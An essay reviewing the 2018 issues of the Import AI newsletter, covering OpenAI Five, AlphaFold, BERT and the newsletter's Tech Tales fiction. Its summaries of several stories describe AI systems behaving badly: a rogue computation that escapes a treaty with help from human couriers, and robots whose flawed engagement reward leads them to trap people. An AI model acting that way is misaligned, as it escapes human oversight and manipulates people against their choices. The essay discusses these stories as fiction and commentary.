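# Import AI, July to December 2018: OpenAI Five, BERT and AlphaFold

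## The newsletter in 2018 and its Tech Tales fiction

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark started it in August 2016 and still writes it. A typical issue summarises seven or eight research papers and news stories, explains why each one matters, and ends with a very short piece of science fiction called "Tech Tales". Issues 101 to 127 came out in the second half of 2018. In those six months OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players, played against professionals at the video game Dota 2; Google released BERT, a language model; and DeepMind, a London laboratory in the same corporate group as Google, entered its AlphaFold system in a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins. The newsletter is a weekly record of how AI looked to a well-placed observer who did not yet know where this work would lead.

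Clark came to AI from journalism. By his own description, he was the world's only distributed systems reporter at The Register, a technology news site, and then the world's only neural network reporter at Bloomberg. (A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. It learns from examples how strongly to connect them, rather than following rules that somebody wrote.) Three weeks into the newsletter, he announced in *Import AI* 4 that he was joining OpenAI, a San Francisco AI laboratory, as Strategy and Communications Director. He would explain AI to "journalists, researchers, regulators, or other interested parties" and keep writing the newsletter in his spare time.

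By 2018 Clark also had a public role in policy. In *Import AI #99* he linked to a US House hearing at which he had testified for OpenAI and for the AI Index, a project that measures the progress and effects of AI. He sat on the Index's steering committee with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, and spent a few hours a week on the project. He was OpenAI's policy director before he left to co-found Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He continued the newsletter after the move, and *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), a blogger's retrospective on fifty issues, opens with number 450.

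Clark worked for OpenAI while judging its rivals' work every week. He dealt with this mostly by putting OpenAI news near the end, under the heading "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", where he wrote "we". Some mentions of OpenAI fell outside that section. In the main part of issue 103, he used its Dota project to illustrate a point about silent software bugs, and in issue 104 he credited an OpenAI toolkit with helping to standardise research methods. He also disclosed personal ties, sometimes comically. In issue 108, his recommendation of a talk by the computer scientist James Mickens ends with a "bias alert" about an evening spent glueing together a cardboard pyramid for him. When DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag, Clark warned that such work had a "militaristic flavor" and put OpenAI's in the same category. The separate heading could not show how working at OpenAI affected his sense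 of which other results were important, which is the part of his judgement most worth testing.

Issue 147 is dated 20 May 2019, and counting back one week per issue puts issue 101 on Monday 2 July 2018 and issue 127 on 31 December. Counting forward from issue 1 gives the same date for issue 101. In issue 2, Clark looked ahead to two question-and-answer sessions on 11 August, which puts issue 1 on about 1 August 2016, a hundred weeks before 2 July 2018.

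### Inside one issue

Issue 102, of 9 July 2018, is a good example of the format. It has seven items by Clark, a notice for a software conference, three policy items by another writer, one link from OpenAI and a story.

One of Clark's seven items has the headline "Think deep learning is robust? Try out IMAGENET-C and think again". The subtitle, set between two rows of dots, is a plain one about the poor robustness of existing models, but Clark's subtitles are often jokes. In issue 110, the one over an item on IBM's plan for AI compliance documents reads "You know AI has got real when the bureaucratic cover-your-ass systems arrive". The ImageNet-C item then describes the method. Researchers at Oregon State University took pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them in 15 ways, such as blur, noise, frost and fog, at several strengths. They showed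 the results to networks that had already finished training, in which a network adjusts its connections over many examples until its answers are right. In a second test, on 10,000 icons in 50 classes, they held back one company's drawing style, or one subtype such as ducks among the birds, and checked whether a network could handle what it had never seen.

Newer networks made fewer mistakes on the damaged photographs than older ones, but their relative robustness had barely improved since AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The researchers concluded that "our superhuman classifiers are decidedly subhuman". Under "Why it matters", Clark wrote that the field has little theory to explain why deep learning works, so researchers have to find out by experiment, and they keep finding networks that are inflexible outside the data they learned from. The item ends with a "Read more" link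 to the paper.

Nearly everything before "Why it matters" is summary, and the opinions in it are usually the researchers'. Clark gives his own opinions in that last paragraph and in a few asides elsewhere. Those passages, and his choice of what to include, show what he recognised at the time.

The conference notice in issue 102 includes a discount code for readers, IMPORTAI20. It isn't labeled "Sponsored", though a similar notice in issue 105 is.

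Matthew van der Merwe, a reader who had offered to help, wrote the newsletter's policy section. In a standing note above it, Clark said that he edited it lightly: "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me, etc." The section appeared in issues 101 to 107, was missing from 108 to 110, and was back by November. Within it, "I" means van der Merwe. In issue 104 he summarised Germany's draft AI strategy with the help of Google Translate, and a week later he passed on a reader's tip about a proper translation. Clark also wrote about policy elsewhere in the newsletter, so readers have to use the section heading, rather than the subject, to tell who wrote an item. In *Import AI 120*, for example, Clark covered a speech on AI by China's leader, Xi Jinping, and further down the same issue van der Merwe doubted whether machines should take their ethics from opinion surveys.

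Throughout these issues, Clark returned to his own idea that AI is "omni-use", meaning that the same components serve many purposes, good and bad. The older term "dual-use" usually refers to just two, civilian and military. He wrote in issue 105 that a system for recognising people in any pose can also be used to surveil them, and that lip-reading software for people with hearing difficulties can be used to eavesdrop on strangers. In an example from issue 99, researchers at the security company Cyxtera trained a network on fraudulent web addresses that had worked, and used it to write new ones. The effectiveness of the addresses against automated detectors rose from 0.69% to 20.90%. Clark pointed out that the generator used the same basic techniques as the detectors.

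Issue 105 led with an interview with Brent Hecht, a computer scientist who wanted peer reviewers to push researchers to discuss how others might abuse their work. Clark was already judging papers by that standard. A week earlier he had reported on a lip-reading system from DeepMind and Google that got 40.9% of words wrong on a test where professional lip-readers got at least 86% wrong. He admired the result but called the lack of any discussion of surveillance in the paper a missed opportunity. In issue 109 he made a similar complaint about a method for tracking pedestrians from one city camera to the next.

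### Where the stories came from

The first 16 issues of *Import AI* contain no fiction. The first story is at the end of issue 17, from about 21 November 2016, under the heading "Crazy&Weird". Clark introduced it by saying he had wondered whether readers would like something of the kind, and that they had voted yes. He presented the feature as new, so an earlier story in the newsletter is very unlikely.

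It is barely a story, as it has no characters and Clark tells it in much the same voice as the news. It is set in 2025 in a Chinese factory that keeps its lights off because only robots work there. Software agents constantly simulate the production line and improve it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward for doing well. When an agent finds a better arrangement, the real robots adopt it. A thousand cameras watch for faults, and the system sends those it can't diagnose to human engineers on an online marketplace. Another part of the factory invents products, flies samples to a focus group by drone and auctions the successful ones to distributors.

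Within weeks, the stories began to include people. Issue 18 had an architect selling a house that changes colour to match its owner's clothes. Issue 19 had a guest piece by a reader, Jack Galler, about a phone that uses a GAN to compose a new song for every moment of a walk in the rain. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks that improve by competing, as one makes fakes and the other learns to spot them. Clark renamed the feature "Tech Micro Tales" in issue 21 and "Tech Tales" in issue 22, at the end of December 2016. The first story under that name is about a programmer awake at two in the morning, trying to find out why his company's tangle of AI systems has started ordering enormous quantities of butter.

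By the summer of 2018 the feature was well established. Issue 99 ran a story by James Vincent, who wrote about AI for a living. In it, an out-of-work actor spills oranges into a fake street so that self-driving cars can learn about rare events, until the producer offers him triple pay to be hit by one. Most stories now ended with a list headed "Things that inspired this story", which mixed technical terms with novels, old poems and moods. These lists are the best guide to what Clark was doing, since the only reason he first gave for writing fiction was the reader vote. In August 2025 he was still advertising a new story, "from the Sentience Accords universe", with issue 423.

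### Four stories from the summer of 2018

Clark's stories show what he was thinking about, not necessarily what he expected to happen. The source of a story is often a few paragraphs earlier in the same issue. "Partying in the sphere", in issue 101, is about an online game with a thousand tiny planets and 150 million people playing at once. The company behind it became fully automated ten years ago and has no staff to answer questions. Millions of players are building a metal scaffold out from one planet, hoping to reach the edge of the map and glitch through it. They study each software update for signs that the "Corporate AI" wants to stop them, but find none. Then glowing letters spelling "keep going" appear above every planet.

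Clark named as inspirations the space game *Eve Online*, the novel *Snow Crash* and procedural generation, in which a program builds game levels from rules. Issue 101 also describes how researchers in Copenhagen and New York trained a game-playing agent on procedurally generated levels. The generator made a harder level only once the agent had beaten an easier one. The story seems to reverse the roles, with a machine setting levels for humanity to work through. Clark doesn't say this explicitly, and he leaves open whether the players should welcome it.

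The theme park story in issue 107 has the longest title of the four, starting with a polite "Can We Entertain You, Sir or Madam?" and becoming pleading, then insistent. A bored rich person, retired at 40, fills a warehouse on a private planet with a replica of early 21st-century city life, staffed by robots. Every bar, coffee shop and phone repair stall has a twin, and the two compete on "interestingness", a score that combines how long visitors stay, how much they spend and how well the robots attract new ones. Tourists come for a while and lose interest, but the owner stays and makes friends with the robots, which get steadily better at holding one person's attention. Almost fifty years after the owner's death, agents go in to settle the estate and don't come out, and neither do the relatives who follow them. Satellite pictures show them all riding scooters and going to clubs, apparently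 happy. The estate company is now in court, trying to avoid sending anyone else, and the judge is hearing a claim that the robots have become skilled enough to make the involuntary look voluntary.

This story comes closest to a technical argument. Its list of inspirations includes the Sirens of the *Odyssey*, self-play, "learning from human preferences" and "mis-specified adaptive reward functions". Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by competing with copies of itself. The twinned shops are a version of this, since each robot's opponent improves as fast as it does. Their reward is flawed because it counts only the minutes a visitor stays, not whether the visitor could still decide to leave. Clark already knew this problem from his day job; in issue 22 he had linked to an OpenAI post about faulty rewards, with a video of a misbehaving boat. One proposed fix is to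 ask people what they prefer, but the story is a decent objection to that, because by the end the robots have shaped the preferences. A week earlier, in issue 106, he had tried a smaller version of the idea. A companion robot in a care home praises a resident for painting a cat in a fishbowl, sees that this makes the person happy, and recommends the subject to others. Eventually there are hundreds of such pictures, and the robot has come to see cats as fish.

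In the untitled story in issue 102, governments and corporations have put together a team to find the source of a "Rogue Computation" that repairs itself and sends harmful software into the world. The investigators trace the uploads to people carrying USB keys and follow them into polluted woodland behind a megacity. There they watch one courier push a key into a socket dangling from a drainpipe and back away, palms raised, while something inside pulls the key in. The couriers belong to quasi-religious groups that worship made-up AI beings. The team's superiors forbid any interference, so the investigators watch more than twenty deliveries go ahead. They eventually find the machine in old bomb shelters and mine buildings, kill the helpers and melt the hardware with thermite. There are rumours that the software already smuggled out will grow into a successor.

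The story's technical idea is that a treaty could limit compute, the amount of processing available to train or run an AI system, and that an inspector could find it. The team estimates the machine at hundreds of exaflops, an exaflop being a billion billion calculations a second. This alone makes it a "strategic compute asset" in breach of "AI-takeoff control treaties". It is more than a thousand times as powerful as the Chinese supercomputer that Clark had called the world's fastest in December 2016. Hardware on that scale needs a lot of electricity, and the investigators find illegal connections to several substations. They count the lack of an internet connection as a small blessing, though the USB keys make it less reassuring. The treaty helps them recognise the machine but does nothing about people who want to help it. Clark listed only *Blade Runner* and the stories of Charles Stross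 as inspirations. In issue 14 he had recommended Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which is full of semi-autonomous AI corporations.

"Ad Agency Contracts for a Superintelligence", in issue 103, is the funniest of the four and has the least technology. A company has built the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and invites advertising agencies to pitch for the launch. It wants brand awareness on the level of the Second Coming or the bombing of Hiroshima. One agency proposes curing cancer and passing off the first cures as random miracles to build suspense before "the big reveal". Another would run online polls on choices such as aircraft fuel efficiency versus methane from cattle, and have the AI quietly carry out whatever wins. The third wants to destroy Pluto and build space stations from the remains. People would blame aliens at first. Shortly before anyone declared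 martial law, the company would admit responsibility through the United Nations and give everybody on Earth a bond paying a share of the profits.

In the list at the end, Clark said he wrote this story because of the "somewhat un-discussed question" of what to do if superintelligence arrives. The three agencies don't discuss that question. They all assume that the company will decide alone what the system does, and will use it on the whole world before telling anyone that it exists. The second agency plans to consult the public about the announcement, and people may vote on its date.

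## OpenAI Five at The International and AlphaFold at CASP13

Most of the systems covered in *Import AI* had only taken tests their makers chose, but two of the best-known systems of 2018 also competed publicly against outsiders. In August, OpenAI Five played Dota 2 against professionals at The International, the game's world championship, and lost both games. In December, DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in its category at CASP13, a protein structure prediction contest. Clark reported OpenAI Five's losses but did not report AlphaFold's win in the weeks after it happened.

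### How OpenAI Five learned to play

Dota 2 is an online game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Heroes collect gold by killing computer-controlled soldiers and each other, and spend it on equipment. A game lasts about 45 minutes. When OpenAI (2018) announced its Dota team, OpenAI Five, in June, it listed what makes the game harder for a program than chess or Go. Players can see only the area around their own side's units and buildings. A hero has about 1,000 valid actions at any moment, compared with an average of 35 in chess and 250 in Go. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game, while a chess game usually ends within 40 moves. Few of OpenAI Five's moves matter much individually, so it is hard to work out which ones won the game.

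A separate neural network played each of the five heroes. Each network was an LSTM, a type that keeps a memory from one moment to the next. It received the state of the game as about 20,000 numbers, through an interface that the game's maker, Valve, provides for bots, so it did not have to interpret images. It output eight values that specified an action, a target and a short delay. The networks had no communication channel between them.

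OpenAI Five began with random parameters and learned entirely by self-play. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to stop it from forgetting how to beat strategies it had abandoned. At first the heroes wandered around the map. Within hours they were collecting gold, and within days they were using basic human strategies.

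The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), already existed. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, but limits how far behaviour can shift in one update. "Better" means a larger sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1 and shrinks each reward according to its delay. OpenAI raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. A reward loses half its weight after about 0.69/(1 − γ) steps, and each step was about 0.13 seconds, so the half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. Five minutes was long enough to make it worth giving up some gold now for control of the map later.

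OpenAI used reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate achievements. A reward only for winning would have given the networks one signal per game. The shaped reward drew on statistics that human players watch, such as wealth, kills, deaths and "last hits", the killing blows that earn gold. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average from each reward so that the two sides couldn't both gain by cooperating. Each hero's reward also depended on a setting called "team spirit", or τ. The reward was (1 − τ) times the hero's own score plus τ times the team's average. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end a hero benefited as much from a teammate's kill as from its own.

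Reward shaping helped a lot. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in an experiment with the earlier one-against-one version, training was about ten times slower. The bot reached a semi-professional level but fell well short of the best version.

OpenAI emphasised that the system used no human data. It was not trained on human games, but people built a good deal of knowledge into it in other ways. They chose the statistics used in the reward and wrote the lists of items and skills that heroes would acquire by hand. They also scripted the courier, the unit that carries items to heroes. During training, they randomly assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving.

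The system trained on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, and played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day. OpenAI's researchers had expected planning over such long periods to need fundamentally new algorithms, but concluded that they had underestimated the existing ones, at least when run at this scale. The result was good evidence for that, but only for problems that suit self-play on this scale, which needs a simulator that can run thousands of games at once and rewards frequent enough to learn from. Many real tasks have plenty of human examples but no simulator, and a method that ignored human examples had little to offer for them.

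### Five games in August

In June, OpenAI Five was beating amateurs at a reduced version of Dota in which both teams had the same five heroes. Before its next public test, OpenAI removed that restriction and began allowing wards, which let a team watch distant parts of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* noted that the system could still use only 18 heroes. The full game had more than 100.

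The test, which OpenAI called the Benchmark, took place in San Francisco on 5 August. OpenAI Five won two of three games against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. The Vancouver games followed seventeen days later.

| Date | Opponents | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Length | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Benchmark team | OpenAI Five | 21 min 37 s | OpenAI Five |
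| 5 August | Benchmark team | OpenAI Five | 24 min 53 s | OpenAI Five |
| 5 August | Benchmark team | The audience | 35 min 47 s | Humans |
| 22 August | paiN Gaming | A third party | About 51 min | Humans |
| 23 August | Chinese star players | A third party | 45 min | Humans |

The choice of heroes, known as the draft, mattered a great deal. In June, OpenAI had trained the network to estimate its chance of winning at any point in a game. Eighteen heroes give about 11 million match-ups of five against five, so the team could run the estimate on the first frame of each one and search for the best draft. According to OpenAI (2018), the system's estimate was 95% after the first draft, which human observers thought was about even, and 76.2% after the second. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for the system. Its estimate was 2.9%, and although it rose to 17% at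 one point, the humans won.

The version that played in August had been training since 9 June, through six major revisions. After each one, OpenAI used a technique it called "surgery" to carry the learned settings over into the changed network, rather than starting again from scratch as it normally would have. For example, one output had controlled both where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, and heroes kept dropping wards in the direction they were walking. The engineers replaced that output with two identical copies, which could then learn separately. Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit fourteen people with developing and training OpenAI Five, and list surgery first among their contributions.

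OpenAI Five faced much better opponents in Vancouver. The first, Brazil's paiN Gaming, was among the world's top 18 teams but had already been eliminated from the tournament. Its players had won an average of $350,000 each in their careers, and the Chinese players in the second game had won about $1 million each. OpenAI judged in *The International 2018* (2018) that its system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, and attributed the first defeat to "high-level strategic pushes" by the humans.

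OpenAI had also changed the rule on couriers. At the Benchmark each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack continuously instead of going home to recover. In Vancouver each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill. OpenAI had begun training under the new rule only six days before it published the results, but it did not think the change explained the losses. It blamed insufficient training, bugs and the remaining scripted parts.

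Two games can't settle that, since the opponents, the draft and the courier all changed at once, but the lengths of the games are suggestive. OpenAI Five won both of the August games in the table that ended within 25 minutes and lost all three that lasted longer than 35. Its style depended on early pressure, which free healing made easier to sustain. When the humans survived that pressure, they had time to out-plan it. But the losses also came with a sabotaged draft or far stronger opponents, either of which could produce the same pattern.

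### The newsletter's coverage

Clark worked at OpenAI, and its June announcement lists him among the project's contributors, but he gave these games little space. Issue 101 has a one-sentence description with a link. Issue 104 announces the Benchmark in two sentences and links to an interview with Mike Cook, a games researcher who wanted the bots to teach him rather than beat him. In issue 103, Clark mentioned that fixing bugs had greatly improved the Dota system. The June announcement had included the best example, a bug that gave the heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, but he left it out.

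The win on 5 August does not appear in issues 105 to 110, although issue 106 came out the next day and may have been too early to include it. Clark did cover Dota in issue 105, summarising a system that predicted the winner of a match from the state of play. He wrote that games of this type were rapidly becoming a testbed for reinforcement learning.

Issue 109 reports the two defeats under a headline that ends "loses twice". The text is almost word for word from OpenAI's blog, including a reference to the Benchmark "17 days ago", which was out of date when the issue appeared on 27 August. It explains how the new games differed from the Benchmark but doesn't mention that OpenAI had won it. There is no "Why it matters" paragraph. Clark would hardly have left out the victory and printed the defeats if he had been using the newsletter to promote his employer. But readers got only OpenAI's account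 of the defeats, including the consoling remark about the first 20 to 35 minutes, and no independent opinion from someone well placed to give one.

In issue 102, Clark described and gave his opinion of a similar DeepMind project, in which agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III. Teams in Capture the Flag try to steal each other's flag. DeepMind trained a population of agents over about 450,000 games and let them evolve their own internal rewards. The agents could usually beat humans on maps they had never seen. Two professional games testers played against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games, with 6.3% drawn. On predefined maps, though, people could gradually find weaknesses to exploit.

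Clark thought the pace of progress had made such results seem "weirdly unremarkable", and that this was a mistake. Teamwork seems to need many of the mental abilities that people consider special, he wrote, yet relatively simple algorithms had learned it, apparently without much difficulty. He drew the same lesson from the Dota work, which was that existing techniques with large-scale training could produce systems that beat talented humans at tasks requiring teamwork and long planning.

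OpenAI's account partly explains the teamwork. By the end of training, each hero received the team's average reward, so it gained nothing by acting selfishly. Blitz, one of the Benchmark players, had described the bots as "five selfless players that know a good general strategy", and OpenAI had set that selflessness directly. The networks still had to discover how to help each other without communicating, but in August, working together seems to have been less of a problem than late-game strategy.

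Because these games have military themes, Clark also wanted researchers to think harder about how they presented such results and who else might take inspiration from them. His point was about the signal leading laboratories sent by choosing combat games as their showcase, and he did not repeat it in the notices about Dota. He did not suggest that a Dota bot could fight a war, and the need for a simulator would have been a serious obstacle to that.

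His technical judgement held up well. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the European team that had won The International in 2018, by 2–0 (Synced, 2019). Its early pressure now worked against the reigning champions. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes a game in which the bots were destroying buildings inside OG's base after 17 minutes.

The main change since Vancouver was more training. The 2019 version had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, up from about 10,000 years at The International. By OpenAI's count, it had used 800 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 35 for the Benchmark version. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) The 2019 version beat the Vancouver version in 99.9% of games, which supports OpenAI's explanation that the system lost in Vancouver mostly because it needed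 more training. The match was still not the full game, because the two teams chose from a pool of only 17 heroes.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is fairly easy, but measuring the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Since 1994, CASP has tested how well computers can predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years, its organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not published, give the sequences to the competitors, and compare the predictions with the measurements. Entrants can't choose convenient proteins or tune their methods to the answers, whereas OpenAI had much more control over its matches.

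DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its method started by searching genetic databases for related sequences, usually versions of the same protein in other species. These sequences contain indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so the two tend to evolve together. Other groups already used this pattern to predict which residues touch.

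For every pair of residues, AlphaFold's neural network predicted the probability that the distance between them fell within each of 64 ranges, from 2 to 22 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A contact prediction only indicates whether two residues are close, while a distribution of distances also constrains pairs that are far apart and shows the uncertainty of each prediction.

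The next step turned those probabilities into a score for any proposed shape. In simplified form, the score is the sum of −log P(d) over all pairs, where d is the distance between two residues in the proposed shape and P(d) is the probability the network gave it. A shape with likely distances has a low score. DeepMind added terms to account for the angles along the chain and to keep atoms from overlapping. The program then improved the shape by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all the angles a little to lower the score. It did this from many starting points and kept the best results. DeepMind switched to gradient descent partway through the contest, replacing an older, more complex procedure that assembled structures from fragments.

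The most revealing category was free modelling, for proteins with no known structure similar enough to serve as a template. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans, Jumper and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections in this category and fell short on the other 19. The next best method managed 14. On the assessors' summed score, which measures how far each group stood above the average, AlphaFold had 52.8 and the runner-up 36.6.

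Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Harvard Medical School who worked on the same problem, responded within days in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He estimated that the field had advanced about twice as far as it normally did between contests. He also pointed out that academic groups had already been working on the main ideas, including distance prediction, and attributed much of DeepMind's lead to excellent execution. This made the result more uncomfortable for specialists, and he asked why universities, and drug companies with far more at stake, had let a newcomer overtake them.

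DeepMind announced the result on Sunday 2 December, and issue 123 of *Import AI* came out the next day. Its long item on DeepMind is about a plan to have AI agents learn their goals from people. No issue from 122 to 129, the last of which came out six weeks after the contest, mentions AlphaFold or CASP13.

One possible reason is that DeepMind had published no full paper. Most of Clark's items summarise a paper, and the one on AlphaFold did not appear until January 2020. But he sometimes worked from other sources. He used a news article to write about a start-up that planted trees by drone, and he opened issue 127 with a press release about Christmas shopping through Amazon's Alexa. He also covered medical research, including a study in issue 123 of how many chest X-rays a network needs to learn from. AlphaFold was unusual for an AI result in late 2018 because its importance was clearest to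 biologists. Clark's regular sources were AI papers, and he may not have seen, as a biologist would, how large the jump was.

The jump at CASP14, in 2020, was larger. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. It was a new design rather than a bigger version of the old one. In 2018 the network predicted distances and a separate procedure looked for a shape to fit them, so the network could not be trained on errors in the final shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans, Pritzel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that produces the positions of the atoms itself. One part repeatedly compares the related sequences with its current estimate of how the residues relate, and another turns the result into a three-dimensional structure. The system then feeds that structure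 back in and refines it. Because training covered the whole process, every part could be adjusted to reduce errors in the structure.

DeepMind released the code in 2021, and by the following year its free database, built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, held predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. That October, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. In issue 101 of *Import AI*, van der Merwe had reported that the British government had appointed Hassabis as an adviser on AI.

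## BERT and the cost of computing power

*Import AI* covered Google's language model BERT much faster than it covered AlphaFold. Google published the paper on 11 October 2018, and Clark covered it eleven days later in issue 117, writing in the subtitle that language modelling had entered its "ImageNet-boom era". He meant that language research was about to take off as image recognition had after 2012. But the last paragraph of the item was about the hardware Google had used and who else could afford it.

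### Filling in the blank

BERT is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer processes each word in a passage using information from the others. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every key to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole passage, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into weights. The larger version, BERT-Large, repeats this through 24 layers and has 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

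A few months earlier, OpenAI had trained a Transformer to predict the next word of a text. That model used only the preceding words, since there would be nothing to predict if the input included the next word. Google wanted BERT to use context from both sides, so it hid some words and trained BERT to predict them.

BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. If a blank marker replaces "flew" in "The bat flew out of the cave at dusk", a model reading from the left has only "The bat", which could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. BERT also has "out of the cave at dusk", which shows that the bat is an animal. It gives a probability to each of about 30,000 words and word fragments, and the penalty is −log of the probability it gave the right one. An untrained network that gives them all the same probability has a penalty of about 10.3. If training raises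 the probability of "flew" to 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.5. The training text was English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all, and BERT had to predict 15% of them. A tenth of the chosen words were left unchanged and another tenth were replaced with random words, because the blank marker never appears in real text and BERT had to work without it.

BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another. For example, the bat sentence would be followed half the time by the real next sentence, "Thousands more followed", and half the time by a random one from another document, such as a line about eggs.

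All this is pre-training, which needs no labelled data. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small output layer and briefly trains the whole network on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Devlin, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that this takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a Google device with four specialised AI chips.

### The results, and the credit for them

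Clark reported that BERT had set records but gave no scores. BERT-Large averaged 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's model. On SWAG, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short scene, it scored 86.3%, compared with 85% for a human expert.

Clark thought the SWAG result was significant because researchers had designed the test that same year to defeat systems that rely on subtle statistical patterns. But *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman, Bisk and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT chose the right ending about three-quarters of the time even without the start of each scene, compared with a quarter for guessing. A program had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise the program's style. On a harder version of the test, BERT scored below 50% and people scored above 95%.

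Clark attributed most of BERT's improvement to its two pre-training tasks, and he ranked predicting hidden words above the next-sentence task. Google's experiments supported that ranking. Removing the next-sentence task lowered the score by 3.5 points on one test but by about half a point on two others. Also restricting the model to reading from left to right lowered its score by another ten points on a test of answering questions from a passage.

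In 2019, Liu, Ott, Goyal and colleagues retrained BERT for *RoBERTa* and got slightly better results without the next-sentence task. When they dropped the task and filled the input with continuous text, scores rose from 78.7 to 79.1 on a question-answering test and from 84.0 to 84.7 on a test of inference. They suspected that Google had removed the task in its comparison but kept feeding the model text in pairs of segments, which would have made the task look useful. Clark had relayed the BERT paper's conclusion accurately, and nobody could have corrected it in October 2018 without retraining BERT. The RoBERTa team, mostly at Facebook, used 1,024 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for training neural networks) for about a day per run.

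### "AI Feudalism"

Google trained BERT-Large on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips) for four days. Clark wrote that this put training the model out of reach of researchers with few resources, and that such methods were arguably splitting the field into low-compute and high-compute research. He added that if Google released the trained model, others would need to pay only for fine-tuning. But he was not sure those researchers should be content with "the proverbial crumbs from rich organizations' tables", and suggested that 2018 might be the year "AI Feudalism" emerged.

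One run took sixteen devices 96 hours, or 1,536 device-hours. Google was charging outsiders between $4.50 and $6.50 per device-hour in 2018, so the run would have cost them about $7,000 to $10,000, which now looks small. A university laboratory could have afforded one run but not the dozens needed to develop something like BERT, and the cost of those dozens was a better argument for Clark's claim than the cost of a single run.

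Google released the code and the trained models at the start of November, less than two weeks after the issue. It said that anyone could now build a leading question-answering system in a few hours on one GPU, though reproducing most of the published BERT-Large results required more memory than ordinary GPUs had. Many academics still used BERT, and in 2020 *A Primer in BERTology*, by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, surveyed more than 150 studies of it. Clark's qualification was therefore correct. But a small laboratory could not use the finished model to find out which parts of the training had mattered, and that work took a company with a thousand GPUs.

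Clark remained worried after the release. In issue 122, at the end of November, he covered GPipe, Google software that divides one very large network across several chips. Using four times as many chips made training 3.5 times as fast, and the resulting network raised the ImageNet record from 82.7% to 84.3%. Clark now wrote that companies would try to soften the inequality by releasing trained models, but that this would not fix the underlying problem. He thought the remedy was probably political, such as more money for universities, and he feared an "us vs them" split among researchers.

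A month later, Clark found a small example of this. Reviewers for a major conference had rejected DeepMind's lip-reading paper, whose results he had admired in July. One comment described it as excellent engineering that others would struggle to build on. In discussing the decision, Clark listed OpenAI, where he worked, among the "big compute" organisations. If anything, his complaint about feudalism is more credible because his own employer benefited from the imbalance.

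### Four minutes or forty dollars

The argument had begun in the summer, over image recognition. In issue 106, Clark reported that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and Hong Kong Baptist University had used 2,048 GPUs to train a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet in 6.6 minutes. (His headline promised 75% accuracy in four minutes, but the four-minute run was of an older network that reached only 58.7%.)

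The team split each batch of images among the GPUs, computed an adjustment to the network on each one, and averaged the results. A batch held about 64,000 images, or 32 per GPU, so the network was adjusted only about 20 times in each pass through ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. With so few adjustments, each has to be large, and large adjustments can make training fail. The team therefore used LARS, which sets the size of the adjustment separately for each layer. Clark described LARS as a way of switching between number formats, but that was a different part of the system.

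He compared computers to telescopes because a bigger one lets researchers run more experiments and so see further. He worried that the race would divide research into "low compute" and "high compute" environments and widen the gap between universities and industry. The same argument appeared two months later in the item on BERT.

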